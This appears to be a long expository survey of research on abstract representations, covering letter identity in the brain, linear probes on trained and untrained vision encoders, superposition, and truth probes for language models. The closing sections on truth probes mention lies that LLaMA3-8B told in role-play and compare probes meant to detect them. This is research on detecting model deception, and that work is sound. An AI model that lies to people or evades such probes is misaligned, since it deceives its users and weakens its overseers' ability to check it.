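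LHD's copying errors are also evidence that letter identities exist apart from shapes. When LHD copied lists of mixed-case words, letters from one word often intruded into the next, but they took the case of the letters they replaced. After "CaR", for example, "mAt" might become "mAr", with a lowercase "r" even though the "R" in the earlier word was a capital.

### Judging letters in an unfamiliar font

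To test whether healthy readers use allographs, Rothlein designed a font from straight lines on a grid, with every character the same height and width. One group rated how similar pairs of these characters looked. A second group rated the same characters after Rothlein flipped and turned them, which made them hard to recognise without changing how much any two overlapped. A third group rated characters in Consolas, an ordinary font.

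Ratings of the upright characters correlated with the Consolas ratings at 0.67, and the correlation was 0.28 lower for the turned characters. If people had judged only the shapes in front of them, the two correlations should have been about equal. People who recognised the letters apparently judged them partly by what those letters usually look like.

Rotation alone might change how similar a shape looks to others. Rothlein tested this with invented characters and found that changing the orientation lowered the correlation between two rounds of ratings by only 0.018, far too little to explain the drop of 0.28.

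Letter identity also correlated more strongly with the upright ratings than with the turned ones, but this effect disappeared once Rothlein controlled for the Consolas ratings. In a second experiment, however, people had to decide quickly whether two characters were physically identical, and they were slower to answer "different" when the two were forms of the same letter, even after Rothlein controlled for shape, Consolas similarity and the movements used in writing.

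These results fit stored allographs, but they don't rule out a simpler theory that Rothlein describes. In that theory, people remember many individual letters they have seen and identify a new one by its resemblance to them. Most remembered letters would be in ordinary fonts, so those memories could also pull judgements of the grid font towards Consolas.

### "A" and "a" in the brain

Rothlein and Rapp (2013), in *The similarity structure of distributed neural responses reveals the multiple representations*, looked for abstract letter identities in brain scans. Nine people viewed twelve letters one at a time, in upper and lower case and set in Arial, and pressed a button whenever a non-letter symbol appeared. For many small brain regions, the researchers correlated each letter's activity pattern with that of every other letter.

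They compared these correlations with four predictions, based on how similar the letters look, how similar their names sound, how similar their pen strokes are, and whether they are the same letter. In an example from IGERT, a US research-training programme, "A" looks more like "R" than like "a", so a region that represents shape should respond more similarly to "A" and "R" than to "A" and "a". A region that represents identity should show the opposite pattern.

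A region in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, matched the identity prediction but none of the other three. A region at the back of the right hemisphere matched the prediction based on appearance.

Only twelve of the 276 pairs formed by the 24 letters are two forms of the same letter, so the identity result depends on few pairs. In four of the twelve (K, O, P and U), the two forms look alike, which makes the comparison with visual similarity essential. Rothlein and Rapp measured visual similarity with people's ratings. Rothlein's later experiments suggest that these ratings may be too high for two forms of the same letter, but that bias would make an identity effect harder to find, so it can't explain the result.

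*Letter representations in writing* reports a similar finding from people who wrote letters in a scanner. After they wrote the same letter three times, a left fusiform region responded more when the fourth letter was a different one, as in "tttP", than when only the letter's form changed, as in "qqqQ". It was the only one of eight letter-sensitive regions that responded selectively to letter identity.

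A capital and its small letter also share a name, which could link them without any abstract identity. *Allograph priming is based on abstract letter identities* (2019) tested this in Japanese by briefly flashing one character before people judged another. The matching character from the other kana set helped much more than a kanji (a character of Chinese origin) with exactly the same pronunciation, so sound alone can't account for the effect.

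Rothlein's dissertation also compared brain responses to written letters and spoken letter names, and found a left fusiform region that represented a letter's identity in both. This test is the strictest, although people who hear a letter's name may picture its shape.

### What learning to read might add

Janini and colleagues argue that learning to read doesn't have to change visual features, and that readers instead learn to use features they already have for objects. To test this, they asked 222 people to find the odd letter among six, assuming that similar letters take longer to tell apart. The best layer of the object-trained AlexNet correlated at 0.69 with the resulting similarities, out of a maximum of about 0.89 given the reliability of the data. The later layers of the letter-trained network barely correlated with them, and retraining the object network on letters didn't improve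 its match. Janini and colleagues also cite work in which researchers decoded letters from the visual cortex of monkeys that had never learned to distinguish them.

On this account, the object-trained network has useful shape directions, and the letter categories come from the probe's training labels. The direction from Q to G may be nearly the same in every font, which would make the representation abstract with respect to font. But the network would still have no category that includes both "G" and "g".

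These experiments used only single lowercase letters, so they don't show how readers connect uppercase and lowercase forms. General features may be enough to recognize allographs, but abstract identities require learning which shapes represent the same letter. A test that varies only the font would not show whether that learning had happened.

The two lines of research conflict on one point. Janini and colleagues predict that in the brain region most responsive to words, learning letters lengthens each letter's activation vector without changing its direction, and preserves the letters' relative similarities. If that also held across cases, "A" would remain closer to "R" than to "a" after someone learned to read. Rothlein and Rapp found the opposite order in the left fusiform gyrus, close to that region. Scanning people before and after they learn a new alphabet with two cases would show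 whether the order reverses with learning.

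## One scene in two drawing styles, and what random features can do

A linear probe can score well even on an untrained network, because it can read almost any smoothly varying property from enough random features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared trained and untrained networks on scenes drawn in two styles. Training usually improved a probe's transfer from one style to the other, but it made little difference in CLIP.

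### Reading a position from random waves

Suppose a set of images shows a dot, and the property to probe for is the dot's horizontal position $z$. This is a quantity instead of a label, so the probe outputs a single weighted sum, and its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of } z}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average position scores 0.

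Now suppose each activation is a wave, $\cos(wz + b)$, with random values of $w$ and $b$. No single wave gives the position, but a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate almost any smooth curve, including the straight line the probe needs. Fitting the probe finds suitable weights.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) turned this into a practical method. Kernel machines learn curved boundaries by measuring how similar each new example is to the training examples, which is slow for large datasets. Rahimi and Recht replaced these comparisons with a linear fit to random waves. On one dataset of 32,000 examples, 500 waves gave a 14.9% error rate after nine seconds of training, while an exact kernel machine took seven minutes to reach 15.1%. But on a forest dataset where memorising individual examples helped, 5,000 waves gave an 11.6% error rate, compared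 with 2.2% for the exact method.

Kutluozen and colleagues prove a bound for random features in general. With $d$ features and $k$ properties to read, the best probe's expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{k K^2 B^2}{d},$$

where $K$ limits the size of each feature and $B$ is larger for properties that change more abruptly. Doubling the number of features halves the bound. The position of a dot changes smoothly from image to image, so a modest number may be enough. Whether a letter is an O or a Q can depend on one small stroke, so reading it from random features may take many more.

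A probe on random waves also works for positions absent from its training data, provided they lie between familiar ones. This differs from the memorising that lets a probe pass a random split at a layer with 260 unrelated vectors. Using only new test images therefore doesn't rule out success based on random waves.

### Reverse R² and spectral concentration

Kutluozen and colleagues compare random features with what they call a linear world model. In such a model, the activations are little more than a weighted sum of the factors, meaning the numbers that generated the image. They write the activations as $f = Az + \mu + \varepsilon$, where $z$ now lists all the factors, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with the factors. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations. Reverse predictivity turns this around and measures how well a linear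 function of the factors predicts the activations:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\text{tr}(A\,\text{Cov}(z)\,A^\top)}{\text{tr}(A\,\text{Cov}(z)\,A^\top) + \text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The trace, tr, sums the variances of all the activations, so the formula gives the share of the total variance that the factors explain. If two activations hold one factor each and eight others vary independently with the same variance, a probe predicts both factors perfectly, but reverse $R^2$ is only 2/10.

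Even a very orderly representation may be unable to reach 1. Two factors can explain variation in at most two dimensions, so reverse $R^2$ can't exceed the share of variance in the two largest principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues divide by this ceiling to compare networks. (It is unrelated to the within-condition ceiling, which is a probe's score.)

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors account for the main directions of variation. For $r$ factors, it is the reverse $R^2$ computed on the $r$ largest principal components after rescaling them to equal variance. The third diagnostic is transfer to another condition, which Kutluozen and colleagues relate to CCGP.

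A low reverse $R^2$ is not evidence against an abstract representation. If the direction from Q to G were identical in every font but accounted for only 2% of the variance, a probe could transfer perfectly even though reverse $R^2$ for that distinction would be at most 0.02.

### Where random features catch up

The researchers first tried the diagnostics in a simulation with two factors, the coordinates of a point in a square two units wide. They converted each point into 256 random waves and passed these through a small network. They left some copies of the network untrained and trained others to output the coordinates, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

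In the untrained networks, ordinary $R^2$ rose with the number of activations and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. These are the results at a width of 1,024:

| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
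| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay raised reverse $R^2$ because it penalizes large weights, which are needed to read a factor from a direction with little variance. This favored solutions that put the coordinates in the network's main directions of variation. Without weight decay, the coordinates accounted for less of the variance, but the probe worked just as well outside its training range.

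For the last column, Kutluozen and colleagues trained the probe on points within 0.8 of the centre and tested it on the rest of the square. The score separated trained from untrained networks at small and moderate widths, but the untrained ones scored almost as well at large widths. One reason is that the typical random wave repeats only after about 1.8 units, nearly the width of the square, so a curve fitted in the middle stays fairly accurate for some distance beyond it.

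High transfer in a wide layer is therefore weak evidence of learning unless an untrained network of the same width does clearly worse on the same test. But the simulation used only one drawing style and held out only a range of coordinates, which is unlike holding out a font. The random-feature bound doesn't guarantee that weights fitted in one style will work in another. An untrained network's transfer between styles depends partly on how similar the pictures are.

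### AquaWorld and WestWorld

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, which draws each scene from a list of 32 numbers. Twelve are fixed shirt colours. The other 20 set the positions, facing directions and skin hues of four people and the positions of two animals. A program draws the same list in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld and two horses in WestWorld. Each style has 10,000 scenes, and the probes read the 12 position numbers for the people and animals.

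The dataset is crossed, because every layout appears in both styles, and the positions vary independently of one another. The researchers tested six vision transformers: three sizes of DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2, CLIP, and DeiT, which learned to classify photographs. They also tested ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Each cell below gives the trained network's score, then the score of an untrained copy.

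| Encoder | R² within a style | Reverse R² | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
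| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Five of the six transformers transferred much better than their untrained copies. The sixth, CLIP, did only slightly better, so its score of 0.34 is weak evidence that training on captioned images gave it a position direction common to both styles. The untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one, but Kutluozen and colleagues leave it out of their counts because its normalisation layers had never adapted to any images. Most of the comparisons, including CLIP's, use a single untrained copy, and a copy with different random weights might score differently.

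The transfer scores are correlations because an ordinary $R^2$ was useless here, falling as low as −58.8 for the frozen probe. The researchers subtracted each style's average activation, but the activations also differed in scale between styles. Correlation is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale, much as AUROC is unaffected by a shifted threshold. When they rescaled the base DINOv3 probe's output using half of the target images, $R^2$ reached 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.91 within a style. The probe therefore lost most of its accuracy when the style changed, even with rescaling that a frozen probe wouldn't normally get.

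Kutluozen and colleagues put more weight on another comparison. When they averaged DINOv3's activations over the whole image, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between the networks barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.42, which they take as evidence that what training adds does not depend on style. But the same gap in correlation represents more explained variance when the correlations are higher. Squaring the correlations gives roughly the share of variance that a rescaled probe would explain, and by that measure the gap shrinks from 0.57 to 0.37.

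The gap within a style also depends on how the researchers fitted the probes. Untrained activations vary 14 to 29 times less than trained ones, so the same penalty on large weights restricts the untrained network's probes far more. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network, the gap within a style fell to 0.22, while the gap across styles stayed at 0.42. The trained DINOv3's advantage under the new style is solid, but it closely matched the advantage within a style only because both networks' probes had been fitted with the same penalty.

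### More than a random map, less than a linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training produces more structure than a random map has, but much less than a linear world model needs. In SVG-World, the trained transformers reached between 26% and 47% of the ceiling on reverse $R^2$, and the untrained ones about 5%. In the base DINOv3, the 17 largest principal components contained 90% of the variance that positions could predict, while in its untrained copies it took 55 to 59. Larger DINOv3 models gave better probe scores, but positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance. That makes sense for a general-purpose encoder, which has many other properties to represent.

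Results from raw pixels make the case for learned structure look weaker. On SVG-World images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a linear probe reads the positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995, higher than from any encoder. Reverse $R^2$ is 0.17, or 42% of the ceiling, which is within the range of the trained transformers. Each person and animal moves within its own fixed lane, so a linear probe can locate it from which pixels in that lane have changed. Kutluozen and colleagues do not report how well the pixel probe transfers between styles, a score that would show how much of the encoders' transfer comes from the pictures themselves.

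The lanes also make the task easier than finding an object anywhere in an image. In a separate test with two cartoon faces that could appear anywhere, no property of either face had an $R^2$ above about 0.45, even in the trained DINOv3.

On simpler pictures, reverse $R^2$ can be higher for the untrained network than for the trained one. On dSprites, a set of plain shapes on an empty background, it was 0.61 for untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for trained DINOv3, although a probe read the factors better from the trained network. Most of the variation in such pictures comes directly from the factors, so a network that changes its input very little scores well.

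### Concepts encoded along a curve

Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low on reverse $R^2$ and spectral concentration. Hue is an example, because the colours form a circle. Suppose two activations are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is an object's hue, from −180° to 180°. These activations depend only on hue and determine it exactly, yet the best linear probe for $\theta$ has an $R^2$ of 0.61, and reverse $R^2$ is 0.30. If the hues cover only half the circle, from −90° to 90°, the figures rise to 0.99 and 0.83.

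A probe can transfer between styles even though hue is represented on a curve. If the same circle represents hue in AquaWorld and WestWorld, a probe trained in one scores 0.61 in both, its within-condition ceiling. Transfer to a held-out range of hues can fail because the direction in which activations move as hue increases changes around the circle. Near 0°, a small increase moves them along $(0, 1)$. At 90° it moves them at right angles to that, and at 180° in the direction opposite to $(0, 1)$. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a language model's representation of the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. Probes transferred to nearby values of the mean but became less accurate for more distant ones.

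Curvature costs less when the probe only has to separate two labels. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derives the loss for two groups of points on a sphere. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them, which is shorter than the distance along the surface by the factor

$$g = \frac{\sin(\phi/2)}{\phi/2},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the groups as seen from the centre. Suppose the probe's AUROC would be 98% if the surface were flat. Groups a quarter of a circle apart lower it to 97%, and groups on opposite sides to 90%.

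In practice, linear probes may lose little by ignoring curvature. In *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, Lutterbach and Hoy (2026) corrected linear probes for curvature in five encoders' representations of galaxies, which raised $R^2$ within small neighbourhoods by only 0.006 to 0.010.

### Unseen combinations of concepts

A linear probe can also fail when every concept has a fixed direction. Networks may represent more concepts than they have activations, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so concepts interfere with one another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interference can make a probe score badly on combinations of concepts missing from its training data.

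A small example with three concepts and two activations shows how. Let the strengths of the concepts, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, lie between 0 and 1, with two concepts active at a time. Their directions are 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The probe has to detect whether $z_1$ is above 0.5, and its training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. The weights $(1, 1/\sqrt{3})$ give an output of $z_1 - z_3$. This works perfectly in training because concept 3 is active only when concept 1 is not. But when concepts 1 and 3 appear together with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the output is 0.1, which wrongly indicates that $z_1$ is below 0.5. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe's accuracy on this pair is 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

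Increasing $z_1$ moves the activations along $w_1$ whichever other concept is active, so the abstraction score $\alpha$ is 1. The representation is abstract, but the probe still transfers badly. Adding the missing pair to the training data wouldn't fully solve this, because no linear probe can classify all three pairs perfectly. A decoder given the three directions can, by identifying which two concepts are active.

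Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. In training, the concept of interest appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the test only with concepts from the other half. A decoder that was given the true directions and searched for the few active concepts in each example was about 97% accurate. When it had to learn the directions from the activations, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions poorly and was less accurate than the probe.

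Sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative to probes, are small networks that learn a long list of directions and express each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In the simulations, they had no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly. Replacing the autoencoder's quick estimate of which concepts are active with a full search didn't help, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

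The evidence from real language models is more limited. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the search with learned directions averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. But those tests used familiar kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language.

Kutluozen and colleagues held out combinations in pictures and found almost no loss. They took the two factors with the most values, removed half of their combinations from training in a checkerboard pattern, and tested probes on the missing half. For the base DINOv3, $R^2$ stayed at 0.42 on dSprites and at 0.85 on MPI3D, a set of robot-arm images. These datasets have only a handful of factors, so their directions are less likely to interfere. The checkerboard also keeps the two factors nearly uncorrelated. In the simulations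 by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the other active concepts helped predict the label during training, and a shortcut like that makes a held-out combination a much harder test.

### Cars without roads

Photographs contain many such shortcuts, because cars tend to appear on roads and horses in fields. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet-50, using 50 photographs with each object and 50 without it. They then found photographs without cars that the car probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to separate these from ordinary photographs without cars. They did the same for every other object.

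The probes in the second set were trained without examples of their targets, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting them, compared with 81% for the originals. The cosine between the two probes' directions averaged 0.62, while it was 0.44 between probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. But the procedure itself produces some of the overlap, because they selected the mistaken photographs for their high scores on the first probe. A classifier that picks out those photographs will tend to recover that probe's direction, whether the probe responds to cars or to roads. Their visualisations give more specific evidence. Images generated to activate the car probe contained road and vegetation, and the building probe often depended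 on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because the sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

A more direct test is to make the background the condition that changes. The researchers kept each object in its test photograph but replaced everything around it with part of a random picture that did not contain the object. Average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained to match the outline of the object started much lower, at 63.3%, and fell less, to 59.0%.

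The drop shows that the probes do not work on such pictures, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from relying on the background. A pasted background can also disturb the network's activations for the object, and no method scored above 61% on the altered photographs. Training a new probe on photographs with replaced backgrounds would show how well a probe can score on them, which is the missing within-condition ceiling. If that probe also scored about 60%, most of the loss would come from the altered pictures rather than from the original probe's reliance on roads and fields.

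## True and false statements, affirmed and negated

Probes that use a language model's activations to classify statements as true or false can do worse than guessing when the form of the sentence changes. Some probes trained on plain statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun", misclassified most negated statements. Later work traced this to two directions in the activations, one of which points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones.

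### Training a truth probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for every token at every layer. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only those at the end of a statement can carry information about all of it. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model true and false statements one at a time and record one layer's activations at the last word or full stop. They then fit a classifier to predict each statement's known label from these activations alone.

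The labels record what is true in the world, while researchers usually want to know what the model represents as true. The two differ when the model hasn't learned the fact. Many studies therefore use facts that the model has very likely learned, such as which country a large city is in.

Several surface cues can correlate with truth. In a dataset about cities, if most of the statements ending in "China" are true, a probe can learn to classify any statement ending in "China" as true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, avoided this by sampling the incorrect countries for their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. A probe trained on cities may still rely on something specific to geography, which would not help it classify statements about Spanish vocabulary.

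The likelihood of the wording is a harder cue to remove. Language models learn to predict the next token, and after "The city of Paris is in" the most probable country is France, which also makes the statement true. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. A probe that detected only how predictable the words were would do well on both.

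After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is still France, but France now makes the statement false. For the negated versions of the same two datasets, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. Adding "not" to the test statements is like swapping the fonts of A and B in the confounded letter dataset, because the cue is still present but now predicts the wrong label.

### Worse than guessing

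Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had already tested truth probes on held-out topics in 2023. They used six datasets of statements, each on a topic such as animals, chemical elements or inventions, and trained each probe on five and tested it on the sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this with a larger language model, LLaMA 30b, and a seventh dataset about capital cities. Accuracy on the unseen topic ranged from 69% to 97%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. The probes were small nonlinear neural networks with three hidden layers.

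Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements about scientific facts and companies, which reversed their labels. About half the statements in each new dataset were true. The table gives accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, after adding other negations to the training data | 60% | 57% | 53% |
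| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, after adding other negations to the training data | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Five of the six scores for probes trained only on affirmative statements were below 50%. Adding negations from the other topic to the training data raised the scores only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different statements.

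The extra training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, which may have lowered the scores. A classifier that had memorised the label "true" for statements about the earth orbiting the sun would tend to give the same label to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Memorising can't explain the first round of scores, because the training data for those probes had no statements on the test topic.

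### Simpler statements and linear probes

Marks and Tegmark suspected that confusing or ambiguous statements had made earlier results unclear, so they wrote simple ones from fixed templates. Their datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added negated versions of the first two, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They used linear probes on three sizes of LLaMA-2 and subtracted each dataset's average activation, which removes the kind of shift that can move a probe's threshold.

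Within a single dataset, true and false statements separated clearly along the main directions of variation in the two larger models. These directions sometimes differed between datasets. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for city statements was roughly opposite to the one for their negations. By layer 12 the two were nearly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. A probe trained on affirmative statements could therefore classify negated ones well, do no better than chance, or get them backwards, depending on the layer.

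Similarly, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the larger LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain two features, truth and possibly close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. If so, training on both kinds of statement should produce a better probe, even though the negated statements contain no new facts.

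Adding negated city statements improved the average score on other datasets, mostly through better results on negated Spanish translations. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", scored above 95% on Spanish translations. Number comparisons and Spanish translations share no obvious topic-specific cue.

Marks and Tegmark checked whether the probes were only detecting likelihood by training a second set on ordinary text whose last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. These likelihood probes classified the Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely statements tend to be false. The models therefore represent something about truth in addition to how predictable the wording is.

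They also shifted the activations of false statements along each probe's direction to see whether the model would label them true. The score is 0 if the shift has no effect and 1 if the model becomes as confident as it is about true statements. For probes trained on cities and their negations, the direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, scored 0.33 in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one, which they call the mass-mean direction, scored 0.85. But the mass-mean direction from the likelihood data scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood almost coincide in the test statements, which were Spanish translations, so this experiment can't show whether the model's answer depended on truth or likelihood. Repeating it on negated translations would be more informative.

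### Adding and cancelling a direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, expressed the two features as an equation. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $c$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

$$m + s\,g + sc\,p,$$

where $m$ is the average for statements with the same topic and form. Truth shifts the activations by $g$ in every statement. It also shifts them by $p$ in affirmative statements and by $-p$ in negated ones. This is the earlier decomposition for letters and fonts, with $g$ as the effect of the letter and $p$ as the interaction.

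The product $sc$ is $+1$ whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed, as with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The direction $p$ may therefore represent whether Paris and France belong together, which fits the idea of close association.

A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction $g + p$. In negated statements, the direction from false to true is $g - p$. The cosine between them, the abstraction score, is

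$$\alpha = \frac{(g+p)\cdot(g-p)}{\|g+p\|\,\|g-p\|} = \frac{\|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|p\|^2}.$$

The second step assumes that $g$ and $p$ are at right angles, but the sign doesn't depend on this, because the numerator equals $\|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2$ at any angle. The probe falls below chance whenever $p$ is longer than $g$.

The next table gives transfer accuracies from the earlier formula, with true and false statements distinct enough for a probe to score 98% when trained and tested on the same form.

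| Length of p relative to g | α | Trained on affirmative, tested on negated | Trained equally on both, tested on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 88% | 96% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 92% |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 22% | 87% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 12% | 81% |

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $p$ and leaves $g$. The probe then works on both forms but loses the extra separation that $p$ provides within each. In the fourth row, accuracy on affirmative statements falls from 98% to 87%.

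A probe's accuracy on negated statements depends on how many of its training statements are negated. If that share is $q$, the average difference between true and false statements has the direction $g + (1-2q)\,p$. When $p$ is 1.5 times as long as $g$, the probe beats guessing on negated statements only if $q$ exceeds about 28%. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, a share of 3%. Under this model, such a small share would raise a linear probe's accuracy on negated facts by only about two points. The actual gain was larger, perhaps because a probe with hidden layers, like theirs, can treat negated statements separately.

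Bürger and colleagues estimated $g$ and $p$ in LLaMA3-8B from five topics at a time and tested them on the sixth. True statements ranked above false ones along $g$, among both affirmative and negated statements, with AUROCs close to 1. The AUROC along $p$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found the same pair of directions in five other models. A direction trained on affirmative statements alone hardly separated true from false negated statements, which suggests that $g$ and $p$ were about equally long in the layer they used.

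The evidence only roughly supports the assumption that $g$ and $p$ are at right angles. The two main directions of truth-related variation are at right angles by construction, and $g$ has a cosine of 0.98 with one and $p$ a cosine of 0.97 with the other, so the angle between $g$ and $p$ could be anywhere from about 64° to 116°.

Even after the researchers removed both $g$ and $p$ from the training activations, a probe could still tell true city statements from false ones, but it did not transfer to other topics. Each topic evidently has its own cues, which would raise a probe's score on a random split.

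### Below chance is not failure to find information

If a probe scores 12% on negated statements, reversing every answer would give 88%. The activations clearly contain information about truth, but its sign depends on whether the statement is negated. Without a ceiling for negated statements, a score of 50% could mean either that the activations encode truth along a direction at right angles to the probe's or that they contain no information about it.

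If the direction is reversed, someone who knows which statements are negated can keep the probe and swap its answers for those statements. Swapping doesn't help if the direction is at right angles, so the probe needs new training data.

A mixed test set can hide the reversal. If a probe scores 98% on affirmative statements and 12% on negated ones, its accuracy on an equal mixture is 55%, so it seems to have found almost nothing. Averaging over topics can have the same effect if the sign of $\alpha$ differs between them. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each form and topic.

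A probe that scores below chance may still have partly captured truth, contrary to what Levinstein and Herrmann supposed. The direction $g + p$ includes $g$, which keeps its meaning under negation. No classifier trained only on affirmative statements could separate $g$ from $p$, because the two always agree on those statements.

### "Banana" and "shed"

The same geometry came up in a dispute about contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. CCS makes two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and subtracts each group's average activation from the activations in that group so that the probe can't just detect which answer is present. It then trains the probe so that its outputs for the two versions add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. To classify a question, it averages the output for "yes" with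 1 minus the output for "no".

Researchers testing CCS added the word "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the other half. The resulting classifier sometimes detected which word was there instead of which answer was true. One critic objected online that this should be impossible because a probe that detects "banana" gives the same output for both versions of a question, so the outputs add up to 0 or 2.

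The reply was that CCS had instead learned a probe that outputs 1 if either the text contains "banana" or the answer is "no", but not both. For a "banana" question it outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and for a "shed" question it does the reverse. The two outputs for each question always add up to 1, and the final classifier separates the two words perfectly.

Such a probe needs a direction for the combination of word and answer, just as $p$ is a direction for the combination of truth and negation. The critic doubted that language models usually have such directions. If they did, a probe trained on "banana" texts to read another property should drop to about 50% on "shed" texts, which doesn't normally happen. The other side answered that the property itself usually has a stronger effect than the combination, so transfer would be close to 100%. It would drop to about 0% only if the researchers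 had first removed the property's own direction, as CCS does. The formula for $\alpha$ covers all three predictions, giving a score near 100% when $p$ is much shorter than $g$, 50% when they are equally long, and near 0% when $g$ has been removed.

Labels solve this problem if "banana" and "shed" each appear with as many true answers as false ones, because the word then doesn't help a supervised probe predict the label. CCS has no labels, so it can't distinguish truth from any other property that divides the questions consistently. More subtraction wouldn't help, because the feature that researchers want CCS to find also combines a property of the question with the answer. On film reviews, it combines the sentiment of the review with the answer that follows.

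### Leaving out whole datasets

Changing the topic, prompt and task together alters a truth probe's input more than negation, which changes one word. Bürger and colleagues compared four linear methods on unseen topics and on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play. Their method, TTPD, estimates $g$, then sets the threshold using a separate direction that represents whether the statement is negated.

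| Method | Unseen topic | Role-played lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 94% | 94% |
| Logistic regression | 95% | 79% |
| Mass-mean | 92% | 91% |
| CCS | 85% | 73% |

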